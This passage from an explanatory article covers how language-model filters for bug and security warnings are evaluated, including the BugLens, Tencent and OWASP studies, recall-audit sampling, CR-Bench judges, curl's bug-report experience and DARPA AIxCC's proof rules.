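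BugLens is a reason to be cautious about such results. Li, Pei and colleagues reported that in their own test it kept all 25 real bugs, 24 from SUTURE and one from CodeQL-OOB, and reduced SUTURE's false alarms from 227 to 9. In the later test it lost 14 of 40 (35%). Keeping all 25 bugs is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 11%, so chance alone can't explain the later result.

The later test may show more losses partly because it counted more of SUTURE's warnings as bugs. It also switched off BugLens's check for possible harm, but that shouldn't have caused more losses, because the check only adds a reason to discard a warning. The choice of model probably matters too. The original result used o3-mini, which the developers picked because it did best. On a subset with 22 bugs, BugLens lost none with o3-mini, one with GPT-4.1, 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

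The same study supports one simple precaution. When the model judged the possible harm, the developers told it to ignore any checks in the code and assume that the attacker controlled the value completely. For o3-mini, this instruction cut the bugs lost at that step from five to zero but raised the false alarms kept from 13 to 38, which the later steps could then deal with. A model that looks for safety checks too early may find one that seems adequate and stop.

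### The Tencent study

A study at the Chinese technology company Tencent seems to show that language models can filter warnings well without such a proof. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method removed 94–98% of false alarms "while maintaining high recall".

The study used 433 warnings that the company's own static analyser raised about its advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 real. The warnings concerned three kinds of bug: using a pointer that points to nothing (29 real), dividing by zero (19 real) and reading or writing outside an array (57 real). The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the route to the suspected bug. A language-model agent then works out whether those conditions can all be true at once, so the decision to discard a warning depends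 partly on the model's reasoning.

| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

"High recall" here means losing between an eighth and a quarter of the real bugs. The study notes that this is below the 90% recall companies expect, and recommends the method as a replacement for only one round of human review.

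So the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. The gap between the 25% lost with GPT-4o and the 35% lost by BugLens could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs. If its true loss rate were 12%, like that of the safest version of LLM4PFA, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of doing so.

The larger disagreement is about false alarms, since BugLens removed only 79% of them with GPT-5.5. One likely reason is that the code differs. According to Du and colleagues, most of Tencent's warnings involved only short fragments of code, because the company's analyser considers little context. Kernel drivers depend heavily on the surrounding system. In the Tencent data, the warnings that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements.

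The mixture of bugs also helped. Division by zero accounted for 139 of the 328 false alarms, and nearly every method did best on that type because its patterns are simple. A reviewer can often settle such a warning by finding the line that checks for zero. The methods did worst on pointer bugs, where the conditions are more complicated.

The researchers may have made the task easier still by leaving out cases with missing code and cases where reviewers couldn't agree on an answer. A deployed filter would have to handle these too. With the incomplete cases included, the researchers estimate that more than 90% of Tencent's warnings are false, compared with 76% in the dataset.

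The labels may also be wrong. Developers judged each warning and different reviewers checked the ones they dismissed, so the researchers consider it highly unlikely that a real bug was missed. But Li, Pei and colleagues found four real bugs among the warnings that SUTURE's reviewers had dismissed, out of 24. If Tencent's reviewers made similar mistakes and a filter repeated them, the real bugs it discarded would be counted as false alarms.

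Nobody has run LLM4PFA on the kernel warnings or EVIDENT on Tencent's warnings, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the code, the bug types or the methods. The comparison shows that a filter can remove nearly all false alarms on easier code and still discard one real bug in eight.

Even when a model's verdict isn't reliable enough to justify discarding a warning, its explanation can save reviewers time. At Tencent, reviewing a warning took about ten minutes per round, and the explanations cut this to about three, so a team can keep more warnings and still have time to review them.

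### Flaws that depend on a judgement

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) show how much the losses can vary with the kind of flaw. They tested language-model agents on the OWASP Benchmark, 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted security flaw. Four static analysers between them flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%.

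They then gave the same agent the programs with real flaws, and it dismissed 314 of 1,411, or 22%. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in another user's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | 1.1% |
| Command injection (slipping commands into the operating system) | 2.4% |
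| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four kinds made up about a quarter of the real flaws but about nine-tenths of the losses. For the first three, the agent can trace the attacker's input through the code and see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Weak encryption works as the programmer intended, so the agent has to know which methods are too weak and whether the weakness matters in that code. It often dismissed these flaws as departures from best practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist.

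EVIDENT's method wouldn't help much with these flaws either. Eva can prove that an array index stays within bounds, but it can't calculate whether a cipher is strong enough. A team could write down some rules of this kind, such as a list of permitted ciphers, and have a program check them.

A filter's precision doesn't show how many real flaws it discards. On 50 warnings from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent identified 93% of the false alarms, and 70% of the warnings it dismissed were false. But the published rates imply that it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat with the same agent dismissed no real flaws but identified only 39% of the false alarms. The sample is small, with only 19 real flaws.

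The agents did much better on 50 warnings about C and C++ projects, taken from code newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 accurate warnings. But these false alarms were unusually easy to refute. At least 12 of them were warnings about unused variables, which can be disproved by finding one line that uses the variable. When the researchers stopped the agent from opening other files, it answered "unknown" to 26 warnings it had previously judged correctly.

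### Refutations that can be checked

Some of the agents' successful refutations could be checked without trusting the agent. In one OWASP program, the user's input seemed to reach a database query, but only if the condition 7 × 18 + 106 > 200 was false. The left side equals 232, so the condition is always true and the query always contains fixed text.

A second program seemed to use ECB, an insecure way of applying a cipher. ECB was only the fallback, and the agent found a configuration file that selected a different mode. This refutation holds only until someone changes the file. EVIDENT's refutations have the same limit, because it analyses the kernel with particular settings, and code that one setting disables may run under another. A team should record the settings with the refutation and repeat the analysis when the settings change.

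A team without a suitable analyser could therefore require the second-stage reviewer to submit a refutation of this kind, and keep the objection if the reviewer doesn't. This is weaker than EVIDENT's rule, since a reviewer could cite the check in the sound driver and be wrong. But the requirement would at least stop a reviewer from dismissing a flaw by calling it unimportant or by citing a protection that nobody can find.

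The reviewer also has to judge the flaw it was asked about. DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed 145 false alarms when asked directly but kept them when it worked as an agent with tools, often because it had found something else to criticise, such as an error message that revealed too much. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that some of these complaints may be valid. Such complaints should go back to the start of the process as new objections, because they don't show whether the original one was true.

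Keeping objections by default only when the software fails gives much less protection than requiring proof before discarding them. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a whole batch of warnings if the call to the language model fails, times out or returns an unreadable answer. This prevents a failed call from counting as a rejection. But if the model returns a readable answer that labels a real vulnerability a false alarm, the filter discards the warning without requiring proof.

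## Measuring how many real flaws the filter discards

To find out how many real flaws a filter throws away, somebody has to check some of the objections it discarded. The procedure is:

1. Log every objection before any filtering, along with the version of the work, the kind of flaw alleged, the evidence, and the critic's model and prompt.
2. Record what each stage of the filter did with the objection and why. Failed calls and unreadable answers need their own category.
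3. Draw one random sample from the kept objections and another from the discarded ones.
4. Ask people who know the work to judge each sampled objection, without telling them which pile it came from.
5. Estimate how many true objections each pile contains, and from that the filter recall.
6. Repeat this for each kind of flaw, and again whenever the critic or the filter changes.

The log has to start before any filtering rule runs, including the simplest. Kodus lost real bugs to a rule about which lines its software could comment on. Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for the ones they must hand over in a lawsuit. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and pundits suggest validating only the machine-learning tool, not the keyword searches and manual review used alongside it.

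### An audit of 1,600 discards

In this example with invented numbers, a team checks every objection a filter keeps and finds that 120 identify real flaws. The filter also discards 1,600 objections. The team checks a random 200 of these and finds that 6, or 3%, identify real flaws.

lost flaws ≈ 1,600 × 6/200 = 48

filter recall ≈ 120 / (120 + 48) = 71%

The estimate is rough because six is a small count. The 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is 1.4% to 6.4% for the share of real flaws among the discards. That corresponds to between 22 and 102 lost flaws, and a filter recall between 54% and 85%.

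The filter was right about 97% of its discards and still lost more than a quarter of the true objections. This happens because the discard pile is so much larger than the number of true objections. With the same 3% error rate and the same 120 true objections kept, the result depends on the size of the pile:

| Objections discarded | Real flaws lost | Filter recall |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5 | 96% |
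| 1,600 | 48 | 71% |
| 16,000 | 480 | 20% |

A harsher critic adds mostly false objections, so a larger share of the filter's discards must be correct to keep recall the same.

A small sample can miss the real flaws among the discards. If the team had checked only 50 discards, it would have had about a 22% chance of finding no real flaws, and might have concluded that the filter was perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns about this in legal searches and notes that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small. In one of his examples, 3% of the documents that the search left behind are relevant, as in the audit above. With samples of 100 retrieved documents and 100 left behind, the average estimate of recall is 31%, but the true figure is 25%.

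Sampling the kept pile as well, instead of checking all of it, adds uncertainty. Webber recommends calculating the interval for recall by simulation. For each pile, a program draws plausible totals of true items from a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the sample result with a weak starting assumption (both parameters set to 0.5). It calculates recall for each pair of totals and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. The commonly used normal approximation does worse when true items are rare. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search in 2009, it gave an upper limit of 107% for recall.

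Webber also found that doing 20% of the checking on the kept pile and 80% on the discards gave nearly the narrowest interval in the cases he tried, though it made the estimate of precision less accurate.

A promised "margin of error of ±5%" can mislead teams. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, it usually means only that someone drew a random sample of 385. The margin also applies to the share of discarded objections that identify real flaws, not to recall. Five percentage points of this discard pile would be 80 objections, two-thirds the number of true objections the filter kept.

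### Mistakes in the labels

When real flaws are rare among the discards, a few wrong labels can change the result. Suppose 1% of the discards are real flaws, but the people checking them wrongly accept 2% of the false objections. In a sample of 200, they would report about six real flaws, four of them mistakenly. They would then estimate the filter's recall at 71% when it is actually 88%. A second person should therefore check every discard that the first one calls real, which is only six objections here. Finding real flaws that the first person dismissed takes longer, because they could be anywhere among the other 194.

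Duplicate objections can also inflate the estimate of discarded flaws. If the filter discards one objection to a flaw but keeps another, the flaw is still reported.

Xiong and Zhang spent about 20 hours labelling their 50 warnings from real Java projects, nearly all of which needed checking by hand. At that speed, labelling 200 discards would take about 80 hours. Two experienced programmers separately labelled their 50 C and C++ warnings, agreed on 43, and settled the rest by discussion.

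### Repeating the audit

The overall figure can hide a filter that loses almost every flaw of one kind. Suppose the team divides the 1,600 discards into two groups and checks 100 from each:

| Kind of flaw alleged | True objections kept | Discards | Real flaws among 100 checked | Estimated loss | Filter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 114 | 1,400 | 1 | 14 | 89% |
| Race condition | 6 | 200 | 18 | 36 | 14% |

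The total is still about 71%. A single random sample of 200 would have included only about 25 race conditions, too few for a good estimate. The 89% is also rough because it depends on one objection. Webber recommends this kind of division whenever the share of true items differs between groups, and recommends doing more of the checking in groups where that share is closer to half.

The team should also repeat the audit after changing models, because a new critic will raise different objections. Yang and colleagues found that the best review agent's recall within its top five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9% over five months as new models came out. They advise teams to keep monitoring review quality and to build a benchmark from their own code. Performance fell by up to 25.5% when they tested on one company's private projects instead of public ones, so a public benchmark can be a poor guide.

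With samples of 200, a change in filter recall from 80% to 71% could easily be chance. Keeping the labelled objections and running each new filter on the same set takes less work and detects smaller changes. The team still needs new samples from time to time, since the old set contains only the kinds of mistakes that the old critic made.

### Where the right answers come from

Expert labels are expensive, so many evaluations use other sources of ground truth:

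| Source | What it can measure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on a random sample | Filter recall on the team's own objections | Experts disagree, and a few mistakes matter when real flaws are rare |
| Planted bugs | Recall of both the critic and the filter | Planted bugs may differ from natural ones |
| Past bug fixes | Recall of both, for bugs that somebody fixed | Other true findings count as false alarms |
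| Author reactions | How people respond to objections they see | Nobody reacts to a discarded objection |

Planted bugs are convenient because the team knows where they are. To measure the filter separately from the critic, the team counts only the planted bugs that the critic found and checks how many of those objections the filter kept. However, the result depends on which bugs the team plants. In Xiong and Zhang's test on planted flaws, the agent dismissed 22% overall, but it would have dismissed very few if the test had contained only injection attacks, and most if it had contained only weak encryption and hashing.

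Testing a filter on bugs that were fixed in the past avoids the need to invent bugs, but it covers only bugs that somebody noticed. Xiong and Zhang's 50 Java warnings show how many real flaws this can miss. The warnings came from project versions that each had a known vulnerability with a published fix. Matching the warnings to these fixes identified 2 as real, and manual inspection found another 17. An evaluation based on the fixes alone would have counted those 17 as false alarms and given a filter credit for discarding them.

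Tracing a fix back to the change that caused the bug also introduces mistakes. The usual method selects the last change to the faulty lines, but that change may only have tidied them up. Yang and colleagues used a language model to remove such cases, which cut 1,168 pairs of fixes and suspected causes to 736. After further screening, they checked 40 bugs from the final collection by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer.

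Human review comments have a similar bias. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent revises a program using an AI reviewer's comments, and then has to pass tests based on human reviewers' comments, so the AI reviewer gets no credit for a real bug that the humans missed. Yang and colleagues add that human comments can be nitpicks that the code's authors accepted for social reasons. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) uses a different set of reference findings, built from corrected code, and does not report precision because a comment that matches none of the findings may still be right.

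Authors' reactions are the easiest data to collect, but they don't show how many real flaws a filter discards. OpenAI's figure for comments that led to code changes, for example, covers only comments that authors saw. A filter could raise such a figure by discarding every objection that is hard to check, including those that point to real bugs. Showing authors a small random sample of the discarded comments, mixed in with the kept ones, would help, though an author may still dismiss a real bug.

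### CR-Bench

CR-Bench is a good example of how the choice of ground truth affects a result. Pereira and colleagues built it from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects and the code that fixed them:

1. A program uses `git blame`, a command that shows which change last touched each line, to trace the repaired lines to the pull request that introduced them.
2. It drops bugs that it can't trace to exactly one pull request.
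3. A language model drops bugs that it thinks a reviewer couldn't have prevented.
4. The model writes a short description of each remaining bug and labels its category, impact and severity.

This produced 584 tasks, including a verified subset of 174. The third step may make reviewers look better than they are, because it can remove the bugs that are hardest to find.

A judge model then classes each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion or noise. Besides recall, the main measures are:

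- precision = hits / all comments
- usefulness = (hits + valid suggestions) / all comments
- signal-to-noise ratio = (hits + valid suggestions) / noise

The first study ran two agents on the verified subset: a single-shot agent, and one that uses a method called Reflexion to look for bugs it missed. The Reflexion agent also has instructions to keep any objection it has doubts about. As the first section showed, it had higher recall but about twice the share of noise. The other measures were:

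| Model | Agent | Precision | Usefulness | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single-shot | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Reflexion | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single-shot | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | Reflexion | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Precision is very low because only the one known bug counts as a hit. The published rates imply that the single-shot GPT-5.2 agent made about 1,320 comments, of which 47 were hits and more than 1,000 were valid suggestions. A filter that kept the 47 hits and discarded everything else would have had perfect precision and filter recall on this benchmark. Many of the suggestions may have concerned style or speed, so nobody knows how many real flaws the filter would have discarded.

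The two measures even disagree about which GPT-5.2 agent is better. Reflexion wins on precision and loses on usefulness.

In a larger study by the same researchers, Reflexion raised both recall and usefulness, so the tradeoff between recall and noise did not reappear. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of agent with four models and three judges, and both measures improved for every model with every judge. With GPT-5.2, average recall rose from 28.9% to 33.0% and usefulness from 86.2% to 89.8%.

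The researchers had also changed the judge's instructions, telling it to call a comment noise only if the comment was really annoying or unhelpful. That change probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. With the same judge model as in the first study, the single-shot scores for usefulness barely changed, while the Reflexion scores rose by 23 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 for GPT-5-mini. Reflexion also scored higher than single-shot for GPT-5.2 under a stricter set of instructions. The reason is unclear, but the reversal weakens the earlier evidence that asking a critic to look for missed bugs greatly increases noise.

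The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of agent. These are the usefulness scores that three judges gave to the same comments by GPT-5-mini:

| Judge | Single-shot | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.6% | 41.7% |

The judge's instructions also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of the single-shot GPT-5.2 comments useful under the main instructions, but only 35.4% under a version the researchers called lenient. A team that uses a language model to label discarded objections could therefore get an estimate of filter recall that depends mostly on the judge and the wording of the prompt. Comparing two filters with the same judge is safer than trusting either filter's score on its own.

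People didn't agree with each other much better. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments, and any two of them gave the same label between 48% and 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7% of the comments. It mostly erred by classing hits as valid suggestions, which would make recall look too low.

The second study also shows that a reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. On average, the judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

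### Scoring a critique claim by claim

Objections that mix true and false claims are hard to filter and hard to audit. If a critic writes that the median function "returns the wrong answer for lists of even length and changes the caller's list", and only the first claim is true, neither "true" nor "false" fits the whole objection.

MetaCritique, the claim-by-claim scoring method in *The Critique of Critique*, was an early way to deal with this. GPT-4 does every step. It writes a reference answer and the reference critique used for recall, splits the critiques into claims, and judges each claim with an explanation that a person can check. *The Critique of Critique* tested the method on 100 questions about tasks such as reasoning and summarising, but not coding. On individual claims, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 85–89% of the time, about as often as another person did. MetaCritique's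 combined scores for model-written critiques correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the human labellers used the same claims and references that GPT-4 had written.

Because the method judges each claim's truth separately, a correct finding that is missing from the reference critique doesn't count as a false alarm. This avoids the main bias of known-bug sets. Recall still depends on the reference, so a critic gets no recall credit for finding a flaw that GPT-4 overlooked. Precision also counts harmless facts such as "the function sorts the list", which a critic could add to improve its score, so an audit of a filter should count only the claims that allege a flaw.

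### Signs of a failing filter

One problem that shows up in the log before anyone labels a sample is a filter that approves nearly everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* points out that a filter that keeps every warning loses no bugs but is useless, so a team should always look at the number of false alarms removed alongside the filter recall.

High approval may also come from failures unrelated to judgement. QASecClaw keeps a whole batch of warnings when a call to its model fails, so an outage would look like many approvals. EVIDENT left only one of 200 warnings unresolved with GPT-5.5, but 47 with GPT-5.4 mini. Among the false alarms it resolved, it removed 64–68% with every model. More warnings therefore remained with the smaller model mostly because analyses were unfinished, which a team can fix differently from bad verdicts. Adding objections known to be false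 will show whether the filter can still reject anything.

Rejections may also be concentrated in one kind of flaw, and those discards are the ones to sample first. This doesn't prove that the filter is at fault, since the critic may report more false flaws of that kind, as Tencent's static analyser did with division by zero.

Evidence that passes the checks without bearing on the claim is the hardest problem to see. A quotation can be real but irrelevant, and a test can fail for a reason unrelated to the alleged bug. Measuring only the final list of objections won't reveal this. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), evaluations of systems that combine language models with static analysers usually measure the end result and don't isolate how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence.

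A team can check whether the filter uses the evidence by attaching the evidence for one objection to a different one. If the filter accepts the mismatched pairs about as often as the genuine ones, it isn't using the evidence. When the evidence is a failing test, the team can repair the alleged bug and run the test again. If the test still fails, it was detecting something else.

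## Choosing a filter for the kind of task

Three questions settle most of the choice:

1. Can a cheap check show that the flaw exists? If so, the critic should have to supply the evidence. If not, somebody has to judge the objection instead.
2. How much does a missed flaw cost compared with a false alarm? This sets the break-even probability, and with it the default rule.
3. Who pays for checking? The break-even formula adds up costs without asking whose they are. Someone who sends in a false objection loses little if somebody else has to spend an hour refuting it.

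The table applies these questions to ten kinds of task. Entries marked (M) rest at least partly on measurement, and the others rest on reasoning.

| Task | Usable evidence | Flaws it would miss | Default for an unproved objection | Second reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic code | A legal failing input, checked against a trusted solution (M) | Failures whose input the critic can't find (M) | Discard after a serious search | Checks that the explanation fits the failure |
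| Memory-safety bugs | A crashing input (M) | Crashes that need repeated runs or a special detector (M) | Keep unless a program analyser rules the error out (M) | Sets up the analysis but doesn't decide (M) |
| Application logic | A test whose result has changed (M), or a quoted requirement | Requirements that nobody wrote down | Ask the author one short question | Removes faulty tests (M) |
| Concurrency | A forced order of operations that fails | Orders the critic didn't think of (M) | Keep | Looks for a lock that prevents the failure |
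| Software design | The lines involved, and a likely change that would go wrong | Faults spread across the whole system | Discard if the reviewer can't decide | Judges whether the fault matters |
| Proofs | A counterexample to a step, or a named gap | Errors in the overall structure (M) | Read the proof again | Confirms each objection and judges how serious it is (M) |
| Data analysis | A recalculation or a statistical test (M) | Bias in how somebody collected the data | Discard, unless trying the correction is cheap | Checks that the test bears on the claim (M) |
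| Factual text | A quotation from a source (M) | Omissions | Mark the claim as unchecked | Judges what the quotation establishes (M) |
| Research papers | A recalculation, or two passages that conflict | Missing controls, invented data | Ask the authors privately | Confirms the error before anyone publishes it |
| Plans | A date or a sum that doesn't work | Bad forecasts, missing steps | Keep if the possible harm is large | Ranks objections by likelihood and harm |

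The defaults are the weakest column. Only one of them rests on measurement, and that is EVIDENT's result on kernel warnings.

Plans are the hardest to check. Anyone can see the conflict in a plan that starts a two-week security review on 20 June and launches the product on 27 June. But if the critic says the supplier will probably deliver late, nobody can prove or refute it in time. The reviewer can only estimate how likely the delay is and how much it would hurt, and compare that with the cost of preparing for it.

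### Security reports to curl

Security reports from outsiders show why the third question matters. The project's maintainers have to check each report, but a bug bounty pays only the person who submitted it.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, often for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl. About 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine.

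If three or four people spend half an hour each, a report takes about 1.75 hours of work to check, so the team was spending about 35 hours per genuine vulnerability. At the same checking time per report, it would have spent less than 12 hours in earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine.

The curl bug bounty stopped at the end of January 2026, after bringing in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paying out over $100,000 since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would pay no more rewards, move its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, and continue to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted AI slop. He decided against an entry fee, partly because it would keep out some people with real findings.

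None of these changes required a reproducer (an input or script that triggers the problem), so we can't tell from the reports that followed what an evidence rule alone would have achieved.

Curl's pull requests are a better guide. About 200 automated jobs build and test each one, and no maintainer has to look at it until they pass. Stenberg said that AI-written pull requests hadn't been a problem, and credited these checks. Security reports had no such check, and fewer than one in twenty was real. However, the bounty paid only for reports, which may explain part of the difference.

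Bounties can't be the whole explanation either, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby, Node and Rails.

In February, Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake and took curl back to HackerOne (*curl security moves again*, 2026). The reports then improved. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) dates what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. The share of reports that were confirmed returned to about 15–16% while the number of reports doubled, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another of his posts. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, *The pressure*, 2026).

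Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main cause. The daily.dev summary mentions a poll that found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, which curl's new rules didn't affect. Better AI tools would affect all of these projects as well as curl.

### What a reproducer proves

A reproducer can show that a bug is real without showing that it is a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 vulnerability reports from November 2026, all with reproducers, from a service that Anthropic runs to scan open-source code. Of these, 41 pointed to real problems, but the maintainers accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities and classified the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the remaining reports weren't bugs. The last had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

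So 91% of the reports in the batch described real problems, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The gap is partly due to curl having recently made its standard for the lowest severity level stricter. But somebody also has to decide whether a reproduced problem matters, and many recent reports use combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use.

Reproducers used to take a lot of work, which discouraged people from sending weak reports. Stenberg says making one now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer is therefore weaker evidence of the reporter's effort, but it still saves the maintainers time. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious memory bug with a complete setup for reproducing it, and curl's security team confirmed the bug within hours.

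Under a strict rule that accepted only demonstrated vulnerabilities, curl would also have lost most of the fixes that came from a long list of "potential issues" Joshua Rogers sent it in 2025. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* says that Rogers had searched with AI tools, and that Stenberg described the issues as mostly smaller bugs, with perhaps one or two security flaws. Stenberg had already made 22 fixes, and Willison counted 49 completed pull requests that credited the list.

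Filtering by who or what found the flaw would have been worse. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Stenberg said that curl had never seen a valid security report made with AI help. By the autumn of 2026, every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have rejected no valid reports at first, but about eighteen months later it would have rejected all of them.

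Curl doesn't seem to have lost many real findings by dropping the reward. By November 2026, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The result might have been different without better AI tools, since Stenberg had expected to lose some skilled researchers.

Curl's maintainers still can't keep up. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release in early October. The team had refused all vulnerability reports in July and ignored the one that arrived by email anyway. A team with no time to check reports discards them by default, whatever its written policy is.

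Since 26 October, the curl project has handled reports according to severity. Reporters send only high- and critical-severity problems privately. They post low- and medium-severity ones publicly, so that anyone can share the work of assessing them. This gives attackers more time to exploit the less severe flaws, but the project accepts that risk because the damage should be limited.

### DARPA's rules on proof

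DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams searched real C and Java projects for security flaws for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counts something as a vulnerability only if it makes a "harness-reachable crash" possible. To prove one:

1. The system chooses one of the harnesses supplied with the project, and submits the exact data to feed into it.
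2. It names a sanitizer if the flaw needs one. A sanitizer is a detector that stops the program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside an array.
3. The organisers run the data through the harness, and the crash has to occur reliably.
4. The crash has to come from a problem in the project, not just in the harness.

A team's score on each project was multiplied by a factor that depended on r, the share of its submissions that were accurate:

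multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

The competition's accuracy penalty was light until most of a team's submissions were wrong, so teams could try uncertain ideas without losing many points, but could not flood the organisers. Unlike a false report to curl, a false submission penalised the team that made it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition in *SoK* and found that the team Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties. Without accuracy penalties, it would have come second instead of third.

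The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the finalists identified 77% of the vulnerabilities, up from 37% in the semifinal. The 77% figure is recall on flaws that can crash a harness, and the proof rules excluded other flaws.

Some exclusions were accidental. One planted flaw in systemd, a component of Linux, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once and discarded valid proofs. Detecting a flaw in a video decoder required a sanitizer for arithmetic overflow, and only one team handled it. Five projects came without harnesses, so nothing found in them could score.

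The effort needed to produce proof also depends on the programming language. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. It found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often has to follow a complicated format. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, which the researchers attribute mainly to language models.

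DARPA's definition itself causes the biggest exclusion. Stenberg attributes only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Some of the other 67 may also cause crashes. A suitable sanitizer can turn certain logic errors into crashes, and the competition's planted flaws included command injection. But a project that copied DARPA's definition without such sanitizers could reject most of its real vulnerabilities.

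DARPA did let teams submit patches without proof, so that they could still address flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger. The organisers tested these patches against their own crashing inputs and those from all the teams. Three teams tried this, but they limited the number of such patches and usually waited before submitting them.

### The two filters on the same reports

The competition also gave teams 13 warnings without proof, 8 valid and 5 invalid, and asked which were valid. Some teams accepted a warning if it matched a crash they had found, while others asked a language model to judge it.

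The last column of the table shows a calculation of how many of the 13 warnings each team would have sorted correctly if a missing answer had counted as a rejection.

| Team | Method | Correct answers | Correct if no answer means "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | Matching crash, or acceptance by a model | 7 of 7 | 12 of 13 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Model's judgement, or a matching crash if unsure | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
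| Team Atlanta | Matching crash | 6 of 8 | 9 of 13 |
| Shellphish | Model's judgement | 9 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Trail of Bits | Matching crash | 1 of 1 | 6 of 13 |

A crash can't show that a warning is invalid, so the teams that relied on crashes often gave no answer. They lost points for this, because a correct rejection scored as much as a correct acceptance. In a filter that discards unproved objections, giving no answer would have counted as correctly rejecting an invalid warning.

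A team that used both kinds of evidence had the best result in the last column, but 13 warnings are too few to rank the methods. Trail of Bits probably did badly for an unrelated reason, since its system stopped working partway through. Team Atlanta's two mistakes came from matching real crashes to invalid warnings.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers differ from C programs on all three questions, though a few of their errors are easy to check. Suppose 31 people rate a treatment from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the paper gives the average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 107/31 is 3.45 and 108/31 is 3.48, so the average can't be right.

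Even this doesn't prove that the result is wrong. If one person skipped the question, the average of 3.47 could be correct, since 30 ratings could add up to 104, and the only flaw would be that the paper didn't mention the missing answer. The arithmetic shows a discrepancy, but someone still has to find the cause.

The more serious errors usually have no such check. A paper may lack a comparison group, or measure something different from what it claims to. A reviewer has to know the field to judge objections like these. Marro and colleagues' adjudicators took about half an hour per claim in mathematics, where the paper contains everything needed to judge the claim. In a laboratory science, settling an objection may require repeating the experiment.

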